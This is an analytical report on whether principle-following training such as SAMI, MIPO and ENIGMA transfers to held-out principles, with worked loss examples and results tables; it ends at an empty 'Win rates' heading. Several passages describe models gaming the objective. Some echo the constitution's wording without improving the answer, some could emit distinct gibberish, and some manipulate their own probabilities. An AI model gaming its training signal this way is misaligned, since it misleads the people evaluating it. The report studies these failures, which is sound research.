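# Do language models trained to follow some principles follow new ones? Evidence from summarisation and related tests

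## What it means to follow a principle that was not trained on

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it. People steer the model mostly by writing what they want into the prompt. Often they are asking for a manner of responding rather than a task, such as short answers, no political side, or words that a child can follow. A principle is a written statement of how responses should be. Researchers can train a model to follow a given set of principles more closely, but they cannot train it on every principle that a hospital, a school or a single user may write later. The training is therefore much more useful if it also makes the model better at following principles it was not trained on. Whether it does is an empirical question, but the question is hard to state precisely because "new" can mean several things, and because a model can appear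 to follow a principle when its output does not depend on that principle.

### Models, principles and judges

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) started with a 137-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. A model that has only been pretrained has been trained on a lot of scientific prose, jokes and sermons, but when given a question, it may be as likely to add a second question as to answer the first.

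Finetuning continues a model's training on a much smaller and more selective dataset. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) used about 2 billion tokens for finetuning, or 0.6 per cent of the pretraining budget. Finetuning on instructions paired with good responses produces an instruction-finetuned model, the kind behind an ordinary chat assistant. The base model is the model as it was before the finetuning under study. It can be purely pretrained or already have some instruction finetuning, like several of the models that Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained further in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*.

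The rest of this report uses terms from *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024). The paper's method, SAMI, finetunes a model to follow written principles. For one experiment, another language model wrote twenty principles for summarising Reddit posts. One is that summaries should be "as scientific as possible", with precise, technical language and a structured approach. Each principle has an antithesis, a written opposite used as a contrast in training. For "scientific", the antithesis is that summaries should use "informal, non-technical language". Some antitheses describe a reasonable alternative, such as plain text in place of emojis, while others describe a defect, such as a disorganised summary that is difficult to follow, which is the antithesis of "coherent". A model that follows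 its prompt should write a bad summary when the prompt contains an antithesis of the second kind.

A constitution is the set of principles or antitheses that a model receives together. In the SAMI experiment, each constitution has two entries, such as "scientific" and the antithesis of "concise". Bell and colleagues put between eight and fifteen principles into each constitution when they generated their training data. A learned principle is one used in finetuning, and a held-out principle is one that the researchers reserve for testing.

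One post in the SAMI data is by someone who has lost 28 pounds over four months and charted it in a spreadsheet. The weight fell in sudden drops, and some of it came back in the week after each one. An invented summary that follows the "scientific" principle might read: "Self-recorded body weight fell by 28 lb over four months. The decline was not monotonic; abrupt losses preceded partial regain within about a week." One that follows the antithesis might read: "Losing weight is a rollercoaster. You drop a chunk, a bit sneaks back, you drop some more. Down 28 pounds though, so hang in there!" If the two were swapped, each would be a poor response to its prompt, even though it would describe the post as well as before.

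Such responses have no answer key, so researchers usually have a second language model compare them. Fränken and colleagues used GPT-4 as this judge. It received the post, the constitution and two summaries in random order, one from the finetuned model and one from the base model. It then wrote a comparison of at most 100 words and named the summary that fitted the principles better. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the finetuned model wins, and chance is 50 per cent. If the judge picks its summary for 170 of 250 posts, the win rate is 68 per cent, which is about the best that SAMI reached on both learned and held-out principles.

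A win rate only measures a model relative to the comparison model. Two summaries of the weight-loss post may both be chatty, but the judge must still name one of them as the more scientific. A model could therefore win 68 per cent of the time and still seldom write anything a scientist would recognise as scientific.

### A principle in the prompt or a trait in the model

SAMI's prompts contain an instruction to summarise the post according to a constitution, followed by the constitution and then the post. If the constitution changes and the post stays the same, the summary should change. Conditional following is behaviour that varies in this way with the principle in the prompt.

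The alternative is a trait that the model shows whatever the prompt says. Suppose a developer finetunes a model only on short summaries. It will write short summaries when the principle is "concise", and a judge will rate them well. It will also write short summaries when given the antithesis, which calls for long ones, and the judge will rate those poorly. A researcher who tested only with "concise" could not tell the trait from conditional following, so antitheses are useful in testing as well as in training.

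Developers have reasons to want either. Standard Constitutional AI works towards traits, since it trains a model on a fixed list of principles. Bell and colleagues object that the right norms depend on the setting (a tutor for young children and a medical assistant need different ones) and that adapting a finished model to new norms can mean repeating much of the later training. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* that retraining a model for every user's preferences does not scale. They instead state the preferences in the system message, a part of the prompt that sits above the user's request.

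Lee and colleagues' training set pairs each of about 66,000 instructions with three different system messages, about 197,000 in all, and each message has its own response. Because the instruction stays the same, only the message can account for the differences between the three responses. In early trials, they had found that openly available models lacked the ability for conditional following, which means varying the response according to the system message. They suspected the cause was training under a single generic message such as "You are a helpful assistant".

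One advantage of a trait is that it still holds when the prompt is malicious or states no principle. Conditional following extends to bad principles too. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could support training models to follow harmful principles, though they expect the benefit for steering to outweigh this risk.

### Held-out tasks, 2021

Testing models on instructions they had not trained on developed alongside instruction tuning, which is finetuning on many tasks, each described in words. Wei and colleagues turned 62 existing datasets into instructions, with ten templates for each dataset, and sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. Some earlier work had counted a task as unseen if its particular dataset was absent from training, but Wei and colleagues left out the whole cluster. To test natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows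 from another), they excluded every inference dataset from training, along with the paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. The resulting model, FLAN, beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw worked examples. Finetuning on the same data without the instructions led to substantially worse performance on unseen tasks, so training on many tasks did not by itself account for the gain.

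A month later, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained a single model, T0, with four task types held out at once. The 11-billion-parameter version matched or exceeded GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Instruction tuning made FLAN models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks, but T0's training helped even at 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues give a different pretraining objective and more varied prompts as possible reasons for the difference.

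A held-out principle resembles a held-out task in that the model must act on a sentence it was not finetuned on. It is a smaller departure from training, because the model still summarises a Reddit post, whereas a new task changes the kind of output, for example from a translation to a label. But it is harder to score. Researchers can usually compare the output of a new task with a correct answer, while many different summaries can satisfy a principle, and to different degrees. A single prompt can also combine several principles, which may conflict.

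In both cases, "held out" means left out of the finetuning. Sanh and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that pretraining text already contains explicit examples of common tasks, such as trivia questions with their answers. The same must be true of "sarcastic" and "philosophical", which are ordinary English words with many written examples. A test on held-out principles therefore measures how much finetuning improved an ability the base model partly had, and cannot show that the model learned a principle from nothing.

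### Five degrees of novelty

Iyer and colleagues refined the 2021 tests by scoring three levels separately: new examples of tasks seen in training, new tasks from categories seen in training, and tasks from new categories. For principles, it is useful to distinguish five levels.

Degree 1 is a new post under a learned principle. The model has practised "scientific" on other posts and now meets the weight-loss post.

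Degree 2 is a new wording of a learned principle. The prompt contains "write this up like a lab report, with exact terms" instead of the sentence about precise, technical language that was always used in training.

Degree 3 is a new combination of learned principles. Training paired "scientific" with "concise" and "humorous" with "empathetic", and the model must now write a summary that is both scientific and humorous.

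Degree 4 is a new principle from the same list. For example, Fränken and colleagues kept five principles out of training, including "philosophical". A philosophical summary of the weight-loss post should draw out what setbacks mean.

Degree 5 is a new principle from another domain, such as a hospital's rule that the summary of a discharge letter must list every drug and its dose.

Principles in degree 4 also vary in how far they are from those used in training. "Sarcastic" was held out too, but it is close to the learned principle "humorous", while "philosophical" is farther from anything in training. Degree 5 usually changes the texts as well as the principles, so a failure there may come from either change. Bell and colleagues report the two degrees separately. They drew 125 training principles and 16 test principles at random from one pool of values that people had expressed about AI in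 general, and tested separately on principles and prompts from finance and medicine.

Success at one degree does not establish success at the next, and performance drops well before degree 4. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports a test of degree 2 in which 36 graduate students wrote instructions for 75 tasks. Three families of instruction-finetuned models did consistently worse with wordings absent from their training. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024) illustrates degree 3 with a model that is trained on positive, male texts and negative, female texts, then asked for a negative, male text. In *Seen to Unseen* (2023), a study of dialogue, an older method called CTRL produced the right emotion in 71.3 per cent of cases for combinations seen in training and 67.3 per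 cent for unseen ones. For the right type of utterance, the figure fell from 43.2 to 33.5 per cent.

The clearest evidence that the degrees differ comes from Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*. They trained two systems to write news items whose topic and length are set by a command. PrefixLM-NL is finetuned to continue from the command. FUDGE-NL adds a classifier that estimates, at every token, whether the text so far agrees with the command, and shifts the choice of the next token accordingly.

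| System in Zhang and colleagues | Nothing held out | New wordings | New combinations | New topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixLM-NL | 61.2% | 50.5% | 59.3% | 22.2% |
| FUDGE-NL | 91.4% | 82.6% | 54.8% | 3.8% |

The first three columns give the share of texts with both topic and length right, and the last gives the share with the right topic alone. FUDGE-NL is far ahead on new wordings but behind on new combinations. On a topic absent from training, FUDGE-NL fails almost completely, while PrefixLM-NL gets the topic right in about one text in five, compared with 96.7 per cent on topics it had trained on. Both systems build on the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, so the relevant result is the reversal in their ranking; their scores are not evidence about how well current models perform. The degrees are also not in strict order of difficulty, since PrefixLM-NL lost more to new wordings than to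 new combinations.

Training can also improve performance at one degree of novelty but not at another. When Iyer and colleagues raised the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024, scores rose on new tasks and new categories but stayed flat on new examples of tasks already in training. A test using only those examples would have missed the benefit of the extra variety.

Even within a single degree, success on a finite set of held-out cases does not by itself show that a model has acquired the rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) takes this point from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that any finite record of use is consistent with more than one rule. A model that does well on "philosophical" and "sarcastic" may be following whatever the prompt states, or it may be doing something narrower, such as imitating the kind of text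 that the adjective names. Both explanations predict the same summaries for every style word, but different ones for "leave out anything the writer would not want an employer to read". Taken strictly, Kripke's argument would also stop anyone from crediting a person with a rule, so no experiment could satisfy it. In practice, it is a reason to choose held-out principles for which the competing explanations predict different summaries.

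## How SAMI trains a model to follow principles

Fränken and colleagues hypothesise that a pretrained model already has a weak statistical connection between a stated principle and the behaviour that would fulfil it. They cite earlier research, which increasingly suggests that finetuning mostly amplifies behaviour already present in the base model. In one such study, 1,000 examples were enough to steer a pretrained model.

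SAMI is designed to strengthen this connection without human preference labels or example answers to copy. The model writes responses under different constitutions, and training then makes each response more characteristic of the constitution that prompted it. The hypothesis also gives a reason to expect transfer, because training may strengthen the output's general dependence on whatever principle the prompt states, which should help with held-out principles too. But training may instead strengthen a separate association for each learned principle, in which case held-out principles need not benefit.

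### Mutual information and its lower bound

SAMI's training objective is an estimate of mutual information, which *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) defines as the reduction in the entropy, or uncertainty, of one variable when another is known. SAMI uses the conditional form:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

X is the post, C the constitution, Y the response and H the entropy. The quantity measures how much learning the constitution reduces uncertainty about the response for someone who already knows the post. It is zero if the model writes the same kind of summary whatever the constitution, so training does not reward a trait that the model shows under every constitution. Conditioning on the post matters because a summary of the weight-loss post mentions weight under any constitution, and that should not count as following a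 principle.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much a response reveals about the constitution in the prompt. If two constitutions are equally likely and a reader can always tell from the response which one the model received, the mutual information is one bit, which is ln 2 or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

An exact calculation would need the probability of each response averaged over every constitution that might have been in the prompt. Fränken and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound called InfoNCE, for information noise-contrastive estimation. It comes from contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. For one post x, take n constitutions and one response written under each:

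I(Y; C | x) ≥ the average over j of log [ π(y_j | x, c_j) / ((1/n) Σ_k π(y_j | x, c_k)) ]

Strictly, the bound holds for the expected value of the right-hand side over such draws. π(y | x, c) is the model's probability of response y given the post and the constitution. The numerator uses the constitution that prompted the response, and the denominator averages the probability over all n constitutions in the comparison.

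Because the matching constitution is one of those n, the ratio cannot exceed n and the bound cannot exceed log n. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025), which builds on SAMI, lists this limit among the known weaknesses of such estimates. SAMI trains with two constitutions per post, so its bound cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Once a summary is far more probable under its own constitution than under the other, making it still more scientific hardly changes the objective. Training therefore favours summaries that are easy to tell apart, which need not be the best summaries for their constitutions.

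### The two contrasts in a worked example

Suppose a model has written two summaries of the weight-loss post, one under a "scientific" constitution and one under an "informal" one. SAMI computes each summary's log probability under both constitutions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Summary | Under the scientific constitution | Under the informal constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | −40 | −42 |
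| Informal | −41 | −39 |

The contrast over constitutions compares the numbers within a row. The scientific summary is e², or about 7.4, times as probable under its own constitution as under the other. Its own constitution gets a share of 7.4/8.4, or 0.88, so the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. The gap in the second row is also 2, so the average loss is 0.13 too. Subtracting it from the ceiling of 0.69 gives a bound of about 0.57 nats. If the constitution had no effect on the model's probabilities, the two numbers in each row would be equal, the loss would be 0.69 and the bound would be zero.

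The contrast over responses compares the numbers within a column. Under the scientific constitution, the scientific summary leads by 1, which gives a share of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Under the informal constitution, the informal summary leads by 3, which gives a share of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. These two losses average 0.18. SAMI's loss is the mean of the losses from the two contrasts, about 0.15 in this example. OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with captions, uses the same two-sided loss.

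Only the second contrast changes when a response becomes more probable by the same amount under every constitution. If the informal summary gained 2 in both columns, the first contrast would stay the same, because the gap within its row would still be 2. The second would rise from 0.18 to 0.66, because the informal summary would then be more probable even under the scientific constitution. Training on the second contrast therefore makes generic responses less probable.

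Fränken and colleagues derive the second contrast from the symmetry of mutual information. The derivation assumes that constitutions are drawn uniformly and independently of the posts, which the experimenter can arrange. It also assumes that the sampled responses are equally probable when averaged over constitutions, which is unlikely for a ten-word summary and a hundred-word one. Fränken and colleagues say they combine the two estimates for greater stability.

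### The training loop

For each post, the program draws two constitutions, and the current model writes a response under each, always choosing the most probable next token. The program then uses the model in training to compute the log probability of each response under each constitution, four in all. It calculates the loss from these values, counting only the response tokens. After each batch of 128 examples, it takes one gradient step, which adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

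This process runs for three iterations. In the first, the base model writes the responses and then trains on 256 examples in two gradient steps. In the second, the resulting model writes responses to the other half of the dataset, but training restarts from the base model and takes four steps on 512 examples. The third iteration restarts from the base model again and takes six steps on 768 examples written by the model from the second iteration. The intermediate models contribute only training data, so the final model is six small steps away from the base model, or twelve in the third experiment, which uses a larger model and twenty principles.

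So few steps are hardly enough to teach a style from nothing, which fits the hypothesis that the connection already exists. Short training also guards against a failure of the objective. Fränken and colleagues report that training for too long can make the model forget what it knew and output "gibberish". The loss depends only on relative probabilities, not on whether the text is readable, so a model that wrote a different nonsense string for each constitution would reach the ceiling. The usual remedy is to penalise divergence from the base model's output probabilities. In early tests, this made the algorithm more complex and did not help, so Fränken and colleagues relied on short training.

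A second weakness is that responses in the dialogue experiment grew longer with each iteration. Fränken and colleagues attribute this to normalising by average response length, which implicitly favours longer responses. GPT-4, their judge, also tends to pick longer responses, so the win rate could rise even if the model didn't follow the principles any better.

They correct for response length by splitting the comparisons according to whether the finetuned model's response is longer than the base model's, then averaging the two groups' win rates. Suppose a model wins 80 per cent of the 200 comparisons in which its response is longer and 50 per cent of the other 50. Its raw win rate is 74 per cent, but its corrected rate is 65 per cent. Without the correction, SAMI's win rates over the base model in dialogue were higher at later iterations.

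SAMI needs no preference labels, but human choices still affected the result. For dialogue, Fränken and colleagues shortened the principles by hand. They also discarded every sampled response that began with "I'm sorry", to avoid overfitting to evasive examples. Their "harmless" principle requires the model to suggest alternatives when it declines a request. The filter removes plain refusals from the training data, so it may account for some of the improvement on that principle.

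### Results for dialogue and for short summaries

The first experiment finetuned Mistral 7B, a purely pretrained model with about 7 billion parameters, on opening questions from HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the principles "helpful" and "harmless" and an opposite for each. Each constitution combined one version of each principle, which gave four constitutions. The second experiment used Reddit posts and the principles "concise" and "comprehensive". It also included the larger Mixtral 8x7B and compared principles written by Claude Opus with those written by Mistral 7B Instruct, a much weaker model. In both experiments, GPT-4 judged 250 pairs of responses for each condition.

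| Finetuned model and test | Writer of the principles | Win rate over its own base model | Win rate over Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, helpful questions | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, harmless questions | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
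| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The length correction applies only to the dialogue figures, because brevity was one of the principles for the summaries. The last column compares SAMI with ordinary instruction finetuning. Fränken and colleagues conclude from the dialogue results that SAMI aligns models better. But with 250 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about three points, so 54 per cent is compatible with no difference, and 57 per cent is modest evidence of one. The abstract of *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* gives 55 to 57 per cent, while the body of the paper gives 54 and 57.

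On summaries, Mistral 7B finetuned with SAMI did not beat the instruction-finetuned model of the same size. Mixtral did, but it is much larger and was already slightly ahead before SAMI training. Using a stronger model to write the principles made almost no difference to the win rates over the base models, so Mistral 7B Instruct's principles were good enough for this task.

A win over a base model can also have little to do with principles. In one published example, a man writes that his girlfriend is envious of his former partners. The base Mistral 7B begins a summary and then repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit, while the SAMI-trained model writes an ordinary summary. Finetuning on almost any sensible text might have stopped the repetition, and the judge would have preferred the resulting summary under most constitutions.

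The win rates in these two experiments also cannot show whether the model follows the constitution it is given or behaves the same way under any constitution, because the judge compared responses only under the constitution with both desired principles. The evidence that the model follows the given constitution is the estimated mutual information, which rose over the iterations in both experiments.

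Only the change in that estimate between iterations is informative, because its absolute values are hard to interpret. Fränken and colleagues give no unit. For dialogue, the estimate started at 1.27 on helpful questions and 1.91 on harmless ones. With four constitutions, the maximum is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, so a value of 1.91 is impossible in nats, and in bits it would leave almost no room for training to increase it. The summary models started far lower, at 0.10 and 0.19 with the weaker principle writer.

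Some of the dialogue responses also suggest that a model can raise mutual information by repeating the constitution's wording. The "helpful" principle requires responses that are "detailed and insightful". When the user wants to make a pumpkin pie, the trained model promises "a detailed and insightful recipe", but its recipe is about as detailed as the base model's. When the user wants an actor's email address, it replies that personal information is outside "the scope of my constitution". Repeating a constitution's wording makes a response more probable under that constitution than under its opposite, so it improves the score on the training objective even if the rest of the response is no better. A judge who can see the constitution may also rate such responses more highly.

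### What the objective leaves open for new constitutions

SAMI's loss is an average over constitutions drawn from a fixed list, so it does not measure how a model responds to any other constitution. A model that follows whatever principles the prompt states can therefore have the same training loss as one that follows only the principles it was trained on and responds to a new one, such as "philosophical", as if the prompt contained no principle.

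The only reasons to expect the first model come from how training works. Training takes a few small steps from the base model, which leaves little room to store separate behaviour for every principle. Those steps may be more likely to change something all the principles share, such as how strongly the constitution influences word choice. Training also contrasts the same post under different constitutions, so the model can lower its loss only by making its output depend on the constitution. These reasons make transfer plausible but don't prove it.

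Fränken and colleagues name two conditions for SAMI to work. The list of principles must be broad enough for the contrasts to be useful, and the base model must already link each principle, at least weakly, to the right behaviour. A held-out principle such as "sarcastic" easily meets the second condition. The principle "Follow the ward's usual format" fails it if the format appears in neither the pretraining text nor the prompt, because SAMI then has no link to strengthen.

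The objective also gives only a weak guarantee that the model will follow constitutions sampled in training. Suppose one constitution combines "scientific" with "concise", and the other combines their antitheses. Short and long summaries are easy to tell apart, so the model could reach the ceiling by changing only the length, without learning to use technical language. Random pairing makes this less likely over many posts, since other pairs will differ only in the "scientific" entry. Echoing a principle's wording is a harder problem because the habit could transfer to new principles. A summary that opens with "On a philosophical level" is more probable under the principle "philosophical", even if the rest of it isn't philosophical.

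### Two successors: MIPO and ENIGMA

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, ICML 2026) keeps the idea of contrast but replaces the training procedure. Its method, MIPO, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The model writes the chosen response with the correct user context in the prompt, and the rejected one with a random context or none. In one of the paper's examples, a user with a doctorate in mathematics and a twelve-year-old should get different explanations of random variables.

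MIPO's implicit reward is the log of the ratio between a response's probability with the context and its probability without it. The base model supplies both probabilities, so the reward stays fixed during training. SAMI's scores come from the model being trained, so they change as it learns. Nam and colleagues argue that when the reward changes in this way, a model may learn to manipulate its own probabilities without giving better responses, which would also explain why SAMI needs short training. As evidence, they used reinforcement learning to maximise the changing reward directly, which cut the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on one dataset from 63.5 per cent to 39.7 per cent.

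Their experiments also include SAMI as a comparison method. This is useful independent evidence because all their models were already instruction-finetuned and so did not need to learn basic fluency. The table gives the average win rate over three personalisation datasets, calculated from their published results. A larger model from the same family judges each response against either the response that a real user chose or one from GPT-4o.

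| Model | Context in the prompt, no further training | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3% | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 71.0% | 71.4% |

SAMI improved on prompting in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Except on the smallest Qwen model, MIPO was at most about a point better than SAMI, and its figures are for the best-scoring of several ways of choosing the rejected response. Within the Qwen family, SAMI's gain shrinks from about 19 points to 8 and then 2 as the model grows. That might mean larger instruction-finetuned models already use most of the context they receive. But the trend does not rule out gains at larger sizes. In a separate test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with MIPO won 54 to 62 per cent of direct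 comparisons with the untrained model, depending on the judge and the variant.

These results are an imperfect test of unseen principles. To build one dataset, Nam and colleagues took 921 instructions from a benchmark by Lee and colleagues and rewrote each system message as four user contexts, covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. They used 3,600 of the resulting pairs for training and 84 for testing. The two sets share no pairs, but both contain all four kinds of preference, and the win rates are not reported separately for contexts close to the training data and contexts far from it.

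ENIGMA moves further from SAMI's original setting. Its developers at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation took their nine principles from the broadcaster's editorial policies, for example "Do not misrepresent any perspective." They finetuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model with reinforcement learning. The basic reward depends only on whether the model puts its reasoning and answer between the right tags. A SAMI-style loss and a small extra reward strengthen the link between the response and the principle in the prompt, and a penalty keeps the model's internal representations close to their original state.

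SAMI compares constitutions for the same post, but the SAMI-style loss in the appendix of Seneque and colleagues' paper compares across different questions in a batch, each with its own principle. The model can lower this loss without following the principle, because a response about chemistry is easy to match with a chemistry question whatever principle accompanies it. Seneque and colleagues also measured how well a response identifies its principle when the question is kept fixed, and this reached only about 0.1 nats out of a possible 1.1.

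Two training runs used the same positive principles but were labelled by different sets of negative principles: simple negations in one, and descriptions of bad editorial practice in the other. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.50 with the descriptions of bad practice and fell to 0.24 with the simple negations. This difference is large, and the description of the training does not make clear where the negative principles enter. The only other benchmark was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Neither benchmark measures how well a model follows editorial principles, whether learned or held out, so of the three methods only SAMI, in its third experiment, has a separate score for principles deliberately kept out of training.

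## The summarisation experiment with fifteen learned and five held-out principles

The first two SAMI experiments used two principles each, and the judge scored the trained models on those same two. The third finetunes a much larger model, the pretrained-only version of Meta's Llama 3 70B, on fifteen principles and keeps five others out of training. The task is still summarising Reddit posts from TL;DR, the OpenAI dataset used in the second experiment.

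### The twenty principles and the split

Claude Opus wrote the principles. Fränken and colleagues prompted it with a task and two named principles, and asked for a good definition of each, suitable for "aligning a super-human model". They also asked for two antitheses as a contrast. For the third experiment, they had Claude Opus revise its list and make the entries more concise. The table paraphrases the list in its published order.

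| No. | Principle | What the summary should be like | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concise | As short as possible with the essential message intact | Lengthy, with unnecessary details |
| 2 | Comprehensive | Covers all key points | Incomplete, with important details missing |
| 3 | Coherent | Logical order, smooth transitions | Disorganised, difficult to follow |
| 4 | Independent | Understandable without the post | Relies heavily on the post's context |
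| 5 | Objective | Neutral and unbiased | Biased and opinionated |
| 6 | Pirate speak | Full of pirate jargon and phrases | Standard, formal language |
| 7 | Emoji-based | Emojis carry the main ideas and emotions | Text only |
| 8 | Shakespearean | Archaic words, dramatic flourishes | Modern, everyday language |
| 9 | Eloquent | Sophisticated, articulate language | Simplistic, dull language |
| 10 | Humorous | Wit, jokes, amusing observations | Serious and straightforward |
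| 11 | Empathetic | Shows understanding of the writer's feelings | Indifferent to the writer's emotions |
| 12 | Scientific | Precise, technical, structured | Informal and non-technical |
| 13 | Poetic | Figurative language, rhythmic phrasing | Plain, literal language |
| 14 | Minimalist | Fewest words that keep the core meaning | Verbose and elaborate |
| 15 | Skeptical | Questions the post and its unsupported claims | Accepting and uncritical |
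| 16 | Satirical | Irony or mockery that exposes the post's flaws | Sincere and respectful |
| 17 | Philosophical | Explores deeper meanings and universal truths | Superficial, no deeper analysis |
| 18 | Motivational | Encourages the reader to act or think positively | Discouraging and uninspiring |
| 19 | Analytical | Takes the post apart and examines each element | Holistic, no in-depth analysis |
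| 20 | Sarcastic | Subtle, biting humour at the post's expense | Genuine and sincere |

Fränken and colleagues trained on the first fifteen principles and held out the final five. They do not name the held-out principles, but if the training program used the same order as the appendix, the five are "satirical", "philosophical", "motivational", "analytical" and "sarcastic".

If so, "scientific" was a learned principle. The abstract could easily suggest otherwise, because Fränken and colleagues give "summaries should be scientific" as their example in the same sentence that reports the win rate for held-out principles. The examples in the body of the paper, talking like a pirate and using emojis, were also learned principles.

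The principles were split by position rather than at random, and this put similar principles together. All five held-out principles concern the summary's tone or the depth of its analysis. The principles that set a length, a special vocabulary or a format are all among the learned ones. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether training on style principles helps a model follow, say, a new rule about layout.

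### From two principles to two constitutions

For each post, the program randomly picks two principles and, for each principle, either its definition or its antithesis. Suppose it picks "scientific" and "minimalist" for the weight-loss post. These allow four possible constitutions: technical and minimal, technical and verbose, informal and minimal, or informal and verbose. The program contrasts two of them for that post. If it contrasts "technical and minimal" with "technical and verbose", the summaries need to differ only in length.

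The fifteen learned principles form 105 pairs. Each pair has four versions, which makes 420 constitutions. The five held-out principles form ten pairs, which make 40 constitutions.

Anyone repeating the experiment would have to decide whether the two constitutions for a post must differ, because the description leaves this open. If the program chooses the versions independently, the two constitutions will be identical for a quarter of the posts. The model always picks the most probable next token, so it would then write the same summary twice. All four log probabilities would be equal, and the example would contribute nothing to training.

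Choosing principles at random also produces constitutions that no summary can satisfy. "Concise" can appear with the antithesis of "minimalist", so the summary must be both as short as possible and verbose. Among the held-out principles, "sarcastic" can appear with the antithesis of "satirical", so the summary must both mock and respect the post. By a rough count, four of the 40 held-out constitutions contain such a conflict. The judge still has to pick a winner in these cases, but its choice is weak evidence of which model follows principles better.

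Other entries are very easy to satisfy. An ordinary summary is already in modern language, uses only text, and is serious and sincere, so it fulfils several antitheses without any influence from the constitution. These include two of the five held-out antitheses, those of "satirical" and "sarcastic". The base model should already do well on these entries, so training can improve its results only a little.

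### Training settings

As in the earlier experiments, training runs for three iterations and restarts from the base model each time. Fränken and colleagues expected the more varied principles to prevent overfitting and allow longer training, so they doubled the number of batches. The three iterations take 4, 8 and 12 gradient steps of 128 posts each, or 512, 1,024 and 1,536 posts.

The model still gets very little training on any one principle. In the last iteration, each learned principle comes up for about 205 posts on average, and each pair of principles for about 15. If the model improves on a particular pair, most of that improvement must come from training on other pairs.

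The remaining settings are a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the RMSprop optimiser and 16-bit (bf16) precision. Training runs on eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 processors. Responses can be up to 350 tokens long, or 500 in the variant with reasoning.

### The variant that reasons before summarising

Fränken and colleagues ran the experiment in two variants. In one, the model writes the summary straight away. In the other, it first reasons about how to apply the principles, a technique called chain-of-thought. The prompt for this variant starts the reasoning and ends mid-sentence with "The constitution states that", so the natural continuation is to restate the constitution. After reasoning, the model writes "Summary:" on a new line, followed by the summary. In initial tests, the chain-of-thought variant needed less data and produced summaries that reflected the constitution more closely.

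The finetuning prompt is simpler and has no place for reasoning. It contains the constitution and the post, and ends with the label "Summary:". The program therefore seems to discard the reasoning and train only on the summary. If so, the model learns to write, without reasoning first, the summaries that an earlier version wrote after reasoning, and its parameters could retain part of the benefit of reasoning.

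Fränken and colleagues do not state whether the base model also reasoned before writing its summaries for the final test, which compares them with the trained model's. If only the trained model did, its win rate would combine the effects of training and reasoning, and the result would be much less informative. Two details suggest that both models reasoned, though neither is conclusive. In the dialogue experiment, Mistral 7B received the same prompt for generating data and for evaluation. The appendix also prints summaries from the base and trained Llama models side by side under a heading for the reasoning variant.

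It is also unclear which prompt Llama received in the variant without reasoning. The paper gives no separate prompt for Llama. Its summarisation prompt for the two Mistral models ends with the first words of the summary, "The post", which made their responses more consistent. If Llama received the same prompt, every summary in that variant had to start with "The post", including those in pirate speak. That would leave less room for style and could explain some of the difference between the variants.

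### The judge's task

The judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, again set to choose the most probable token at each step. Its prompt included the question "which summary is more aligned with the summarization principles?" The results for learned and for held-out principles each come from 250 data points.

In the first two experiments, the judge received only the constitution with both desired principles. In the third, the test constitutions come from many pairs of principles and apparently include antitheses, since two of the three published samples contain one. This is an important improvement because a trait the model shows under every constitution would help in some comparisons and hurt in others.

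The win rates are not corrected for length, for the stated reason that the summarisation principles explicitly encourage short responses. That reason fits the second experiment better than the third, where only "concise" and "minimalist" call for brevity. Both are learned principles, and their antitheses call for long summaries. None of the held-out principles mentions length, so any preference the judge has for longer or shorter summaries could affect the held-out results.

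### Win rates

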